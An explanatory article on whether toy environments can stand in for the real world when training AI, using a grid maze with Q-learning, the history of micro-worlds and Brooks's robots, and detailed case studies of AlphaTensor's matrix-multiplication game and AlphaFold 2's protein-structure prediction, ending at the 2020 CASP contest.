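# Toy environments and the real world as training grounds for advanced AI agents, with AlphaFold and AlphaTensor as cases

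## What is a toy environment, and what would it mean for one to stand in for the real world?

A toy environment is a simplified world, usually a computer program, in which AI researchers train or test a system on a task with fixed rules, a short list of permitted actions and a score that takes almost no computation. Examples include mazes, board games and simulated tables of coloured blocks. Researchers have used toy environments for more than half a century, and for most of that time they have disagreed about how much success in one shows about how well a system will perform in offices, laboratories and streets. The disagreement matters in practice now that companies train AI agents (systems that take a series of actions towards a goal) for work whose goals nobody can fully write down beforehand.

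### A maze with one exit

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a complete toy environment in a few dozen lines of code. The agent starts in one corner of a five-by-five grid, and the exit is in the opposite corner. On each turn, the agent moves up, down, left or right. The designer can add walls to block its way. Reaching the exit earns 10 points, and every other move loses 1.

The grid and its rules make up the environment, which is whatever an agent acts on and gets observations and rewards from. The observation here is the agent's current square. The reward is the number the agent receives after each move, and its objective, which training is meant to increase, is the total of those rewards. The shortest route takes eight moves. Each of the first seven gives a reward of −1 and the last gives +10, for a total of 3. A route of twelve moves has a total of −1.

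Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which behaviour that earns more reward becomes more likely. Q-learning, one of the methods that this grid is meant for trying out, works with a table. The table has a row for each square and a column for each of the four moves, and every entry estimates the total reward still to come if the agent makes that move there and chooses well afterwards. All entries can begin at zero. After each move the program revises one of them:

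Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the square, a the move, r the reward and s′ the square where the agent lands; the maximum is over the moves a′ available there. The number α sets how far one experience shifts the estimate, and γ sets how much later rewards count. Suppose both equal 1. The agent wanders until it reaches the exit, and the entry for that last move becomes 10. On a later trip it steps onto the square next to the exit, and the entry for that step becomes −1 + 10 = 9. The estimates fill in backwards from the exit in this way until the highest entry at the start is 3, the score of the shortest route. If the agent has kept trying some moves at random, it can then follow the shortest route by choosing the move with the highest entry in each square.

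In this program, the function that takes a move and returns the next square is a simulator, which computes what would follow from an action so that no real corridor is needed. The line that checks whether the agent is on the exit is a verifier, a procedure that automatically checks whether an answer is right or how good it is. In harder problems, a designer may have one without the other. A proof checker can check a proof without simulating anything, while a physics program can compute where every cup on a table ends up without determining whether the table is tidy.

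A person also chose the reward. MiniGrid, an open-source family of grid mazes, uses a different rule from the one above. An agent that reaches the goal gets 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed), and an agent that runs out of time or walks into lava gets zero (*Avoidance Learning Using Observational Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). With a limit of 100 steps, reaching the goal at step 10 earns 0.91 and reaching it at step 90 earns 0.19. An agent that runs out of time one square short of the goal gets the same zero as one that never left its corner, which makes early training hard.

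Designers simplify because trials in a simple world run quickly, use few resources, and can be repeated from exactly the same starting point, and because a bad move breaks nothing. Speed matters even at small scale. *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (2022) used MiniGrid because it was fast, yet training a single agent there still took around 18 hours, and the experiment also trained a "teacher" program to choose mazes, which required training students. Simplification also gives experimenters control. In *Introducing The Tileworld*, Pollack and Ringuette (1990) described a simulated robot in a changing, unpredictable world whose features they could adjust one by one to see which strategies did well under which conditions. The drawback of simplification is that a planning method may succeed only because the agent has few moves to consider.

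### Narrow tasks and real data

Calling a problem "toy" or "real" mixes two questions, how narrow the task is and how real the data are. A narrow task has one fixed kind of input, one fixed kind of output and one measure of success. In an open-ended task, what to do and what counts as success are not fully specified in advance. How real the data are depends on whether the system learns from rules that someone wrote down, from measurements of things that exist regardless of what the designers think, or from live events. Six examples fall in different places on these two scales.

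| Example | How narrow is the task? | How real are the data? |
|---|---|---|
| Go | Very narrow: a board position in, a move out, a win or a loss | The rules of the game generate all of it |
| AlphaTensor, which searches for faster ways to multiply grids of numbers | Very narrow: one kind of mathematical object, one count of steps to reduce | The rules of arithmetic generate all of it |
| AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Very narrow: a protein's chemical sequence in, a three-dimensional structure out | Largely laboratory measurements |
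| Robot simulator | Usually narrow, such as grasping a block, though designers can widen it | Approximate physics |
| Coding sandbox, an isolated computer where an agent writes and runs programs | From one small repair to a whole application | Real software, usually without real users |
| Live company | Open-ended | Customers, staff and money, as events unfold |

AlphaFold does not fit on a single scale from toy to real, because its task is as narrow as Go but its data came from experiments on actual molecules. A live company is far from Go in both the breadth of its tasks and the source of its data, which is perhaps why people so easily treat these two scales as one. AlphaFold is also not an agent in an environment, since it learned from examples with known answers rather than by trial and error.

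Artificial data also vary in how completely they reproduce what they stand for. The rules of Go fully define the game, so a program that applies them correctly leaves nothing out. The same is true of the arithmetic in AlphaTensor. A simulated robot hand is less exact because its friction is an estimate of a real hand's friction, and what the agent learns may depend on the error in that estimate. A coding sandbox can use the same files and compilers that programmers use, but it usually lacks the people around them, such as a client who changes her mind about what the program is for.

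"Standing in for the real world" also has two meanings, which the maze can illustrate. The first is useful output, meaning that the solution to the narrow problem has value in the world. If the grid is the floor plan of an actual building, the eight-move route works for anyone who walks it. The second is transferable skill, meaning that the trained system does well on real tasks it was not trained on. The table of estimates that produced the route lacks this skill, because its entries lead to the wrong place if the exit moves to a different corner.

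A system's output is useful only if somebody wants the answer and the problem captures what matters. If a floor plan omits a locked door, for example, a route planned through that door will fail. The output can be useful even if the system can do nothing else. Transferable skill is a property of the system itself, and only trials on unfamiliar tasks can provide evidence of it, however valuable the system's answer to the familiar task. Later sections consider the evidence for useful output and transferable skill separately.

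### From the blocks world to StarCraft

Both hopes date back to at least the late 1960s, when researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) worked on the blocks world, a table of blocks, pyramids and similar objects that a program could describe and rearrange. The best-known blocks-world program was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote between 1968 and 1970. SHRDLU took typed English commands, moved simulated blocks and answered questions about what it had done and why. A user could explain that a "steeple" was a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, and then tell SHRDLU to build one. About fifty words were enough to describe everything in this world. Winograd said in a 1991 interview that he had worked through the famous demonstration dialogue line by line, and that nobody had tried to make the program reliable enough for a stranger to use.

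Minsky and Papert, who led the MIT laboratory, knew how unrealistic such models were. In *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* (1971), they named them "micro-worlds" and called them a "fairyland" in which nearly every statement would be false of the real world. They defended them with the example of an engineer who analyses a machine. The engineer first assumes that every part is perfectly rigid and that there is no friction, and her equations give the absurd result of infinite resistance to disturbance at one frequency. From experience, she recognises this as a sign of a resonance near that frequency, so she builds a second model with damping and studies that region more closely. The first model helps her find a real feature of the machine because she knows in which ways the model is wrong. Minsky and Papert planned to build a collection of micro-worlds and eventually "knit them together".

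Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, and his brother Stuart, an engineer, argued in the 1980s that micro-worlds could not be combined into the everyday world (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*). Physicists can study a simple isolated system, add complications and join the result to other systems, because the same laws apply to all of them. The brothers thought everyday life was different. The world of business or of the theatre makes sense only to someone who already shares a background of human purposes and practices, so each is an elaboration of the common world and not a part from which it could be built. On their account, a micro-world leaves out that background, and adding more micro-worlds does not supply it.

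For example, one might try to give a program the rule that a child who already has a certain toy will not want another as a present. Dreyfus (1998), in *Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus Presented at UH 1/27/98*, pointed out that such a rule fails for marbles, cookies and dollar bills. But a child can have too many marbles, and one giant cookie may be plenty, unless the child is especially fond of cookies. People handle these exceptions without consulting a list. Dreyfus and Dreyfus suspected that no such list exists, and that common sense is a skill children pick up from years of handling things.

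This criticism of the MIT programme has held up well, since nobody ever joined the micro-worlds into a program with general common sense. It applies less well to toy environments in general, because the brothers were criticising the use of facts and rules that programmers wrote by hand. They regarded neural networks, which learn patterns from examples, as a serious alternative. Large language models have since learned a good deal of everyday knowledge from human writing, which covers far more than any micro-world. Their success doesn't establish how much a system trained only in a small world can apply outside it.

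Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, drew a more practical conclusion from the same disappointment. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) proposed doing without the simplified description, arguing that "the world is its own best model" because it is always up to date and contains every detail, provided that the robot senses it often enough. His robot Allen had three layers of control. The lowest treated every sonar echo as a push away from an obstacle, with nearer obstacles pushing harder. The second picked a random direction to wander in about every ten seconds, and the third headed for distant places. Allen sat in the middle of a room until someone approached, then scurried off. Two smaller robots, Tom and Jerry, were toy cars whose whole control program fitted on a chip of 256 logic gates.

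Brooks also appealed to evolution. He dated single-celled life to about 3.5 billion years ago and humans in roughly their present form to 2.5 million years ago. Since moving and sensing took nearly all that time to evolve, he argued, reasoning and language must be fairly simple once those abilities are in place. He anticipated the objection that symbols were the crucial invention, after which everything went quickly, and replied that robots relying on symbols had performed worse. That evidence came from robot navigation, which is quite different from language or mathematics. Nevertheless, Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports that researchers in embodied AI, who study systems that learn by interacting with their surroundings, still trace many of their principles to Brooks.

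One critic, Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington, agreed that agents need real environments but not that they need robots. *Intelligence without Robots* (Etzioni, 1993) argued that an operating system or a database is already a real-world environment, where experiments are cheap and researchers don't have to solve the mechanics of vision and movement first. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) presented a software agent that used a UNIX command line and the early web to send mail, move files and query search services. Today's coding sandboxes follow much the same reasoning. For the scale of real data, this means that an environment can be real without being physical.

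Minsky and Papert had preferred blocks and children's stories to the puzzles and games of early AI research, but reinforcement learning with large neural networks brought games back in the 2010s, because a game comes with an exact simulator and an exact score. From 2013 the London laboratory DeepMind trained networks on old Atari video games, with the pixels on the screen as the observation and the game's points as the reward. By 2015 a single design with the same settings had learned 49 games, though DeepMind trained a separate network for each. In 2016 its Go program AlphaGo, which had learned from human games and from play against itself, beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. A successor the next year learned without human games. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the rank of Grandmaster in StarCraft II, a war game in which players see only part of the map and must act without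 waiting for turns.

Each of these games gave the player more to handle than the last, but all of them had fixed rules and an undisputed result. People judged each system in the same program where it had trained, so it could count as a success without doing anything outside its game.

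## How did AlphaTensor turn a mathematical problem into a game?

In October 2022 DeepMind published AlphaTensor, a system that plays a single-player game called TensorGame. Every completed game gives a correct method for multiplying two matrices (rectangular grids of numbers), and a shorter game gives a method with fewer multiplications. Computers multiply matrices constantly to render graphics and train neural networks, so more efficient methods are useful outside the game.

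### Seven products instead of eight

Multiplying two 2×2 matrices, A and B, gives a 2×2 matrix C. Each entry of C combines a row of A with a column of B. The top left entry, for example, is c₁₁ = a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁. Each of the four entries needs two multiplications and one addition, so the schoolbook method uses eight multiplications and four additions.

The mathematician Volker Strassen showed in 1969 that seven multiplications are enough to multiply two 2×2 matrices. His method multiplies sums of entries and then adds or subtracts the results.

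| Product | Added to | Subtracted from |
|---|---|---|
| m₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂) | c₁₁, c₂₂ | |
| m₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂) b₁₁ | c₂₁ | c₂₂ |
| m₃ = a₁₁ (b₁₂ − b₂₂) | c₁₂, c₂₂ | |
| m₄ = a₂₂ (b₂₁ − b₁₁) | c₁₁, c₂₁ | |
| m₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂) b₂₂ | c₁₂ | c₁₁ |
| m₆ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂) | c₂₂ | |
| m₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂) | c₁₁ | |

The entry c₁₂ is m₃ + m₅, which expands to a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. The two middle terms cancel, leaving a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, the same result as the schoolbook method.

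Strassen's method isn't worthwhile for single numbers, since it saves one multiplication but needs 18 additions and subtractions where the schoolbook method needs four. But his formulas never change the order of the factors, so they still hold when each entry is itself a matrix. If those matrices are large, saving a multiplication is worth the extra additions, because adding two k × k matrices takes k² additions, while multiplying them by the schoolbook method takes k³ multiplications.

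A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks. Strassen's formulas multiply two such matrices with seven block products, each of which takes seven multiplications, for a total of 49 instead of the schoolbook method's 64. For N×N matrices with N = 2ᵏ, repeating the split k times gives 7ᵏ multiplications, which equals N raised to the power log₂ 7, or about 2.807. The schoolbook method takes N³. For N = 1,024, Strassen's method reduces the count from about 1.07 billion to 282 million.

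A method that multiplies n×n matrices with R products has the exponent logₙ R when applied recursively. A 4×4 method with 47 products would have the exponent log₄ 47, just under 2.778, and would need 229 million multiplications at N = 1,024. Saving two products out of 49 makes this much difference because the saving recurs at every level.

### Writing an algorithm as a sum

A program that searches for such methods needs a uniform way to write them down. Mathematicians have long used a tensor for this, which here is a three-dimensional table of numbers. For 2×2 matrices, the table is 4×4×4, with the four entries of A along one side, those of B along another and those of C along the third. A cell holds 1 if the product of its entries from A and B contributes to its entry of C, and 0 otherwise. Eight of the 64 cells hold a 1, one for each multiplication in the schoolbook method.

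Each multiplication in an algorithm then becomes three short lists of numbers. With the entries in the order 11, 12, 21, 22, Strassen's m₃ is:

u = (1, 0, 0, 0), v = (0, 1, 0, −1), w = (0, 1, 0, 1)

The list u gives the combination of A's entries, v gives the combination of B's entries, and w gives the entries of C that receive the product. Multiplying the lists together produces a table of the same size, written u ⊗ v ⊗ w, whose cell (i, j, k) is uᵢvⱼwₖ. A tensor that comes from three lists in this way has rank one. If R of these rank-one tensors add up to the original table T,

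T = u⁽¹⁾ ⊗ v⁽¹⁾ ⊗ w⁽¹⁾ + … + u⁽ᴿ⁾ ⊗ v⁽ᴿ⁾ ⊗ w⁽ᴿ⁾

then the corresponding R multiplications give the right answer for every A and B. The smallest possible R is the rank of T. Finding it is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method that works for all tensors, and even for 3×3 matrices the answer is unknown. Julian Laderman found a method with 23 products in 1976, and no one has proved that 22 is impossible.

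### The rules of TensorGame

Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, made the search for this sum into a game. The board is a tensor S, which starts out equal to T for the chosen matrix size. On each turn the player writes down three lists (u, v, w), and the program subtracts their product from the board:

S ← S − u ⊗ v ⊗ w

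The player wins by reaching a board of zeros. The moves then add up to T, so together they form an algorithm for multiplying the matrices, with one multiplication per move. A player using the schoolbook method clears one cell per move and finishes the board for 2×2 matrices in eight moves.

Suppose a player opens Strassen's seven-move game with m₃. This clears the cell for a₁₁b₁₂ in c₁₂, but it also puts a −1 and two 1s into cells that were empty, so ten cells are now non-zero instead of eight. Later moves clear them. A player who judged positions by counting non-zero cells would reject this opening, although it belongs to a shorter solution.

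Every move earns a reward of −1, much as every step in the maze did, so the schoolbook game scores −8 and Strassen's scores −7. The game has a maximum number of moves so that weak players can't continue forever. A player who reaches the limit with a non-zero board receives a further penalty equal to an upper bound on the rank of what is left. The program computes this bound by cutting the board into flat slices and adding up their ranks, which are easy to find. If the limit were ten moves and the bound came to six, the total would be −16. Unlike MiniGrid's rule, which gives zero to every agent that runs out of time, this one distinguishes players who nearly cleared the board from those who were far from clearing it.

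The designers also fix the numbers that may appear in the lists, for example {−2, −1, 0, 1, 2}. Using whole numbers keeps every result exact and avoids the rounding errors that earlier numerical methods had to correct. For arithmetic modulo 2, in which 1 + 1 = 0, the set is {0, 1}. A move on the 4×4 board then consists of 48 zeros and ones, which still allows about 280 trillion combinations, compared with a few hundred possible moves at most in Go.

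The subtraction acts as the simulator and the test for zeros as the verifier. Both are exact and take little compute. If a finished game passes the test, that proves the method multiplies matrices correctly, so no further experiment is needed.

### How AlphaTensor practised

AlphaTensor is based on AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. A neural network takes the board as input and produces a sample of promising moves, since there are too many to list, and an estimate of how many more moves the game will take. A tree search simulates these moves, samples further moves from the resulting positions, and explores the most promising lines more heavily. AlphaTensor then plays one of the moves that the search favours. Afterwards, training adjusts the network so that it proposes such moves more readily and predicts the game's length more accurately.

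AlphaZero scores a position by its expected result. AlphaTensor's game has no opponent and no randomness, and its designers wanted one excellent result rather than a good average. AlphaTensor therefore scores a position by the best quarter of the outcomes its network predicts.

The network had too little to learn from when it only played the game. Taking a tensor apart is hard, but Fawzi and colleagues could easily build one by choosing lists at random, multiplying them out and adding up the results. They made 5 million tensors this way, each with a known solution, and trained the network to reproduce the solutions while it also played the real game. This mixture did substantially better than either kind of training alone, which is surprising because random tensors have different properties from the tensors of matrix multiplication. Practice problems can therefore help without closely resembling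 the target. But these problems shared the target's board, moves and goal, so the result is evidence of transfer within TensorGame, and we can infer little from it about tasks with other rules.

AlphaTensor also practiced by playing in different bases, typically about 100,000 random ones as well as the usual one. Changing the basis writes the same multiplication in different coordinates, which makes the board look different but leaves its rank unchanged. A solution in any basis translates back into an ordinary algorithm. That algorithm may contain numbers outside the permitted set, so changing the basis slightly widened the search.

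One agent also learned all the matrix sizes up to 5×5 together. Each game started with a random size, and zeros filled out the smaller boards. Sharing what it learned across sizes improved its results. Training took about a week on 64 cores of Google's specialised AI chips, while 1,600 copies of the program played games.

### What it found

AlphaTensor rediscovered Strassen's and Laderman's methods and found several new ones. For 4×4 matrices modulo 2, it needed 47 products, compared with 49 for two levels of Strassen's method. In ordinary arithmetic, it multiplied a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 matrix with 76 products, four fewer than the previous record. Fawzi and colleagues combined its small solutions to improve the records for more than 70 larger sizes. AlphaTensor did not improve on 49 products for 4×4 matrices in ordinary arithmetic, but it found over 14,000 different methods that use 49, where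 people had known only Strassen's.

AlphaTensor solved small cases of multiplying a vector by a skew-symmetric matrix, whose entries change sign when reflected across the diagonal. The researchers saw a pattern in its solutions for sizes three to six, extended the pattern to every size n and proved that the general method works. It uses (n − 1)(n + 2)/2 multiplications, or about n²/2 for large n, while earlier methods used about n².

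The researchers also trained the agent to find algorithms that ran quickly on particular hardware. When a game ended in a correct algorithm, the program compiled it, ran it on a chip and gave a lower reward for a longer running time. The test was to multiply two 8,192×8,192 matrices, each cut into 16 blocks. On both an Nvidia V100 graphics processor and a Google TPU, the resulting algorithms ran faster than two levels of Strassen's method. They used the same number of block products and more additions, but the compiler could merge their operations more efficiently. An algorithm tuned for one chip did less well on the other. The task was still narrow, but part of the training data now came from the real world, because the reward included running time measured on a physical machine.

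### What people supplied, and what the game left out

AlphaTensor started without any known algorithms for multiplying matrices, but people had already done much of the work. They had long known that such algorithms correspond to sums of rank-one tensors. The researchers chose the matrix sizes, the permitted numbers, the penalty and the move limit, and built a network with a layout suited to tensors. They acknowledged that fixing the permitted numbers was a limitation, because a better algorithm might need a number outside that set. They could give the game other starting tensors without changing its rules, but AlphaTensor could not choose a new question or recognize that a different one mattered more.

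Each move carries a one-point penalty, however many additions it involves. *Fast and accurate subcubic matrix multiplication* (Pernet, Dumas and Sedoglavic, 2025) lists 15 additions for 2×2 matrices in Shmuel Winograd's improved version of Strassen's method, against four in the schoolbook method. The fast methods also tend to be less accurate, because they add large quantities that later cancel, and on a computer that rounds its numbers, each step can magnify the error. The basic TensorGame score does not measure accuracy. Fawzi and colleagues suggested numerical stability and energy use as objectives for future versions.

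The exponent matters most for very large matrices, which can be larger than anyone will ever use. *Improving the Leading Constant of Matrix Multiplication* (2024) points out that the methods with the lowest exponents build on basic cases with more entries than the visible universe has atoms. AlphaTensor's small cases are much more practical, but a program's speed depends on more than the number of products it computes.

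### Random walks and evolving programs

The 5×5 record modulo 2 did not last the month. AlphaTensor had cut it from 98 to 96 products, and Kauers and Moosbauer (2022), in *The FBHHRBNRSSSHK-Algorithm for Multiplication in Z_2^{5×5} is still not the end*, cut it to 95. (The title strings together the initials of AlphaTensor's 13 authors.) They took AlphaTensor's solution and rewrote it step by step until one product dropped out. Their technique, which they called a flip graph, relies on an identity for two terms that share a factor:

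a ⊗ b ⊗ c + a ⊗ b′ ⊗ c′ = a ⊗ b ⊗ (c + c′) + a ⊗ (b′ − b) ⊗ c′

Replacing the left side with the right keeps the algorithm correct. Occasionally one of the new lists is all zeros, so its term vanishes and the algorithm needs one fewer product. A program can make millions of these replacements at random without learning anything.

Kauers and Moosbauer's 4×4 result is more relevant to AlphaTensor's contribution because it shows that finding a 47-product method did not require a neural network. Starting from the schoolbook method, which uses 64 products, the same technique reached 47 with a solution that was not equivalent to AlphaTensor's. But AlphaTensor found one first, and a method is easier to look for once someone has shown that it exists. The 95-product method also shows that a system's output can be useful without further access to the system, since Kauers and Moosbauer needed only AlphaTensor's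 answer.

In May 2025, Google DeepMind came back to the problem with a much more general system. AlphaEvolve searches over computer programs. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe it, a person supplies a starting program and an evaluation function that scores candidates. The system then repeats a cycle:

1. It picks some earlier programs from a database and puts them in a prompt, together with their scores.
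2. A large language model proposes an edit to one of them.
3. The evaluation function runs the edited program and scores it.
4. The database stores the program and its score, so that later prompts can draw on it.

For matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve improved a program that searches for the lists u, v and w, rather than writing the lists directly. The starting program was a standard one that filled the lists with random numbers, measured how far their sum was from T and adjusted the numbers to reduce the gap. The evaluation function ran each new version on a range of matrix sizes from several random starting points. It recorded the fewest terms the program reached and how often it reached that number. To make the answers exact, it rounded every number in the lists to the nearest whole or half.

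In the published example, the language model edited this search program over 15 rounds. Its changes included adding random noise to help the search escape dead ends and a penalty that pulled the numbers towards whole and half values. Both are common techniques in numerical optimisation, which the model's training text would have covered. AlphaTensor had only the optimisation techniques that its designers built in.

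AlphaEvolve's best-known result was a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 48 products in complex numbers, which include the square root of −1. The method also works for real numbers, and it lowers the exponent to log₄ 48, about 2.792. A little-known method of Winograd's, described on the blog cp4space (2022), already used 48 products, but it can't be applied recursively because it needs the entries to satisfy ab = ba, which blocks of matrices do not. Before AlphaEvolve, nobody had beaten 49 with a recursive method outside special cases such as arithmetic modulo 2.

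According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve matched the record for 38 of the 54 sizes it tried and improved it for 14. It fell short on the other two.

### The records in late 2026

Within weeks of AlphaEvolve's announcement, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) presented a version of the algorithm that did not need complex numbers. In late 2026, the University of Lille's online catalogue of records still listed 48 as the best known number of multiplications, on its page *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm*.

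| Matrices | Before AlphaTensor | AlphaTensor (2022) | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| 4×4, modulo 2 | 49 | 47 | 47 again, by a random walk |
| 4×4, ordinary numbers | 49 | 49 | 48, by AlphaEvolve |
| 4×5 by 5×5 | 80 | 76 | 76 |
| 5×5, modulo 2 | 98 | 96 | 95 the same month, and lower since |

No one has found a way to multiply 3×3 matrices with fewer than 23 products. *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices* (2026) presents a large collection of new methods, all with 23. AlphaTensor's record of 76 products has also stood. AlphaEvolve matched it but did not lower it, and the University of Lille catalogue still credited it to AlphaTensor in September 2025.

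Elsewhere, random walks on flip graphs have done best, and they produced the current records modulo 2 for 5×5, 6×6 and 7×7 matrices. Medley, Gokul and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over F_2*, ran more than a billion steps a second on one graphics processor and lowered the 7×7 record from 248 multiplications to 245. Kauers and Wood had extended the walks to move between matrix shapes. *Meta Flip Graph meets Serendipitous Product* (2026) combined that approach with an existing technique, the serendipitous product, and lowered the number of multiplications for 207 shapes.

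Other researchers have worked on additions and numerical accuracy, which TensorGame did not score. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) reduces the 48-product method to 204 further operations, mostly additions, for a total of 252. The schoolbook method needs only 112 for one pair of 4×4 matrices (64 multiplications and 48 additions). The 48-product method saves arithmetic only when applied recursively, where it takes about 7.375 N^2.792 operations for N×N matrices, compared with about 6 N^2.807 for Winograd's seven-product method. If both methods recurse all the way down to single numbers, the 48-product method does less arithmetic than Winograd's only when N exceeds roughly a million. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026) designed another variant for accuracy, reducing the exponent that governs how fast the error bound grows from 2.628 in an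 earlier version to about 2.386.

### Why did a general system overtake the specialist?

AlphaEvolve's advantage over AlphaTensor at 4×4 comes partly from the rules of TensorGame, not from general intelligence alone. TensorGame allowed only whole numbers, and the 48-product methods use complex numbers or halves. Changing the basis could not get round this, because Fawzi and colleagues used only changes that turn whole numbers into whole numbers. AlphaTensor therefore could not have found these particular methods, however well it played.

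People had also widened AlphaEvolve's search. In the published example, the starting program already drew its random numbers from the complex plane before the language model changed any code. The people who chose that program and the rounding rule decided which numbers were available, as AlphaTensor's designers had.

A later result separates the gains from reformulating the problem from those made by AI. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) lowered the upper bound on the theoretical exponent for enormous matrices from 2.371339 to 2.371177. They first reformulated the optimisation problem to run on parallel hardware, which let them handle about 7 million adjustable numbers instead of 25,000. That step gave about 60 per cent of the improvement. AlphaEvolve then refined the optimiser, which gave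 the rest.

Preparing a problem for AlphaEvolve can also take a long time. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with the system, reports that subject experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would guide it towards valid solutions.

AlphaEvolve is more general than AlphaTensor. To apply AlphaTensor to a problem that isn't about splitting up tensors, its designers would have had to invent another game and train another player. AlphaEvolve needs a new starting program and a new evaluation function. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve has since worked on problems from many other parts of mathematics. Novikov and colleagues also found that it did better with stronger language models, so it can benefit from advances in those models that have nothing to do with matrices.

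The matrix results are weaker evidence for generality. Flip graphs, which are more specialised than AlphaTensor and don't learn at all, hold many of the records. If general systems were simply better at this problem, they should have displaced them. AlphaEvolve also searched with a specialised program, which its language model had rewritten for this single task, and it still relied on an exact, automatic score. It automated the work of devising a search method, which AlphaTensor's designers had done themselves, but people still chose the problem and decided how to score the answers.

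## What did AlphaFold take from the real world, and what did its narrow target leave out?

AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of 20 common kinds, and most proteins fold into a shape that largely determines what they do. The input is the order of the amino acids, written as a string of letters, and the output is the 3D position of every atom except hydrogen. Biologists had wanted to make this prediction for about 50 years, because reading a sequence is easy while measuring one structure can take months or years.

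DeepMind's first AlphaFold dates from 2018. AlphaFold 2, the version that became famous, followed in 2020 with an entirely different design. Neither is an agent. Both were trained by supervised learning, in which a program compares the network's predictions with known answers and adjusts the network to reduce the error. AlphaFold's success is therefore evidence about what good data can yield on a narrow problem, but not about whether an agent can learn useful behaviour in a simulated world.

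### From a sequence to a structure

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how AlphaFold 2 starts by searching databases for related proteins, mostly versions of the same protein in other organisms. One of these databases covers 2.2 billion sequences. The program then lines up the related sequences so that matching positions share a column, producing a multiple sequence alignment. Where it can, it also retrieves a few known structures of related proteins as templates.

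The alignment contains indirect evidence about shape. Suppose positions 20 and 75 are far apart on the chain but touch in the folded protein, where a positive charge at one attracts a negative charge at the other. A mutation that reverses the first charge would push the two apart, and the organism does better if a second mutation reverses the other charge. Across many species, the two matching columns of the alignment then tend to change together. This co-evolution suggests which parts of the chain are close together in the folded protein.

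The network works on two tables. One holds the alignment, and the other, the pair representation, has an entry for every pair of positions, so a protein of 300 amino acids has 90,000 entries. Each entry is a list of numbers describing how the two positions relate. The network revises both tables in 48 successive blocks. In each block, it uses patterns in the alignment to update the pair entries, and those entries influence which parts of the alignment it gives weight to.

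The designers also built some geometry into these blocks. If position A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 6 from C, then A and C cannot be more than 11 apart. (An ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide.) No possible object has distances that break this rule. The network therefore updates pairs in triangles, using two sides to revise the third. The designers did not program in the distances, but this layout makes consistent ones easier to learn.

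The next part, the structure module, turns the tables into coordinates. It treats each amino acid as a separate rigid triangle with a position and an orientation. All the triangles start at the same point, facing the same way, and the module moves and turns them in several rounds. During these rounds it may break the chain, so it can improve one region without moving the rest. Other small networks predict the angles of the side chains (the groups of atoms that stick out from the backbone) and estimate how reliable each part of the prediction is. A conventional physics program then corrects bond lengths and clashes between atoms, though this doesn't improve accuracy on the usual scores.

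To train the network, the designers needed a measure of error, known as a loss. Theirs compares the predicted and true structures from the viewpoint of each amino acid in turn:

error = average over k and i of min(c, |pᵢₖ − tᵢₖ|)

Here pᵢₖ is the predicted position of atom i relative to amino acid k, tᵢₖ is its true relative position, and c is a cap. Suppose the network gets both halves of a protein right but sets the hinge between them at the wrong angle. Atoms in the same half as k still match, and the cap limits the penalty for the rest. Using orientations also rules out mirror images. A left hand and a right hand have the same distances between their fingertips, so a loss based only on distances would score them the same. Training also includes other tasks, such as filling in hidden letters in the alignment, which pushes the network to learn how columns vary together.

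The network then runs again with its own output as an extra input, a step called recycling. To see how a prediction developed, Jumper and colleagues extracted a structure after every block in four passes, for a total of 192 structures. For one bacterial transport protein, the network reached the final arrangement within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes Covid-19, it rearranged parts of the structure many times and took nearly the full depth.

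Finally, the designers made more training data from AlphaFold's own predictions. They used an early version to predict structures for 355,993 sequences and kept the high-confidence predictions. They then trained a new network from scratch, with three quarters of its examples from this set and one quarter from measured structures. They cropped the proteins and used alignments with fewer sequences, so that the new network could not easily reproduce the earlier predictions. This improved accuracy considerably. AlphaTensor also trained on synthetic examples, but its designers knew those solutions were correct, whereas nobody had checked the predictions used to train AlphaFold.

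### The blind test of 2020

The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest held every two years, uses proteins whose structures laboratories have not yet released, because an accurate prediction proves little if the answer was already public. Entrants receive only the sequences and usually have three weeks to submit predictions, which independent assessors compare with the measured structures. In the 2020 round, CASP14, 97 research groups tested 215 methods (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*).

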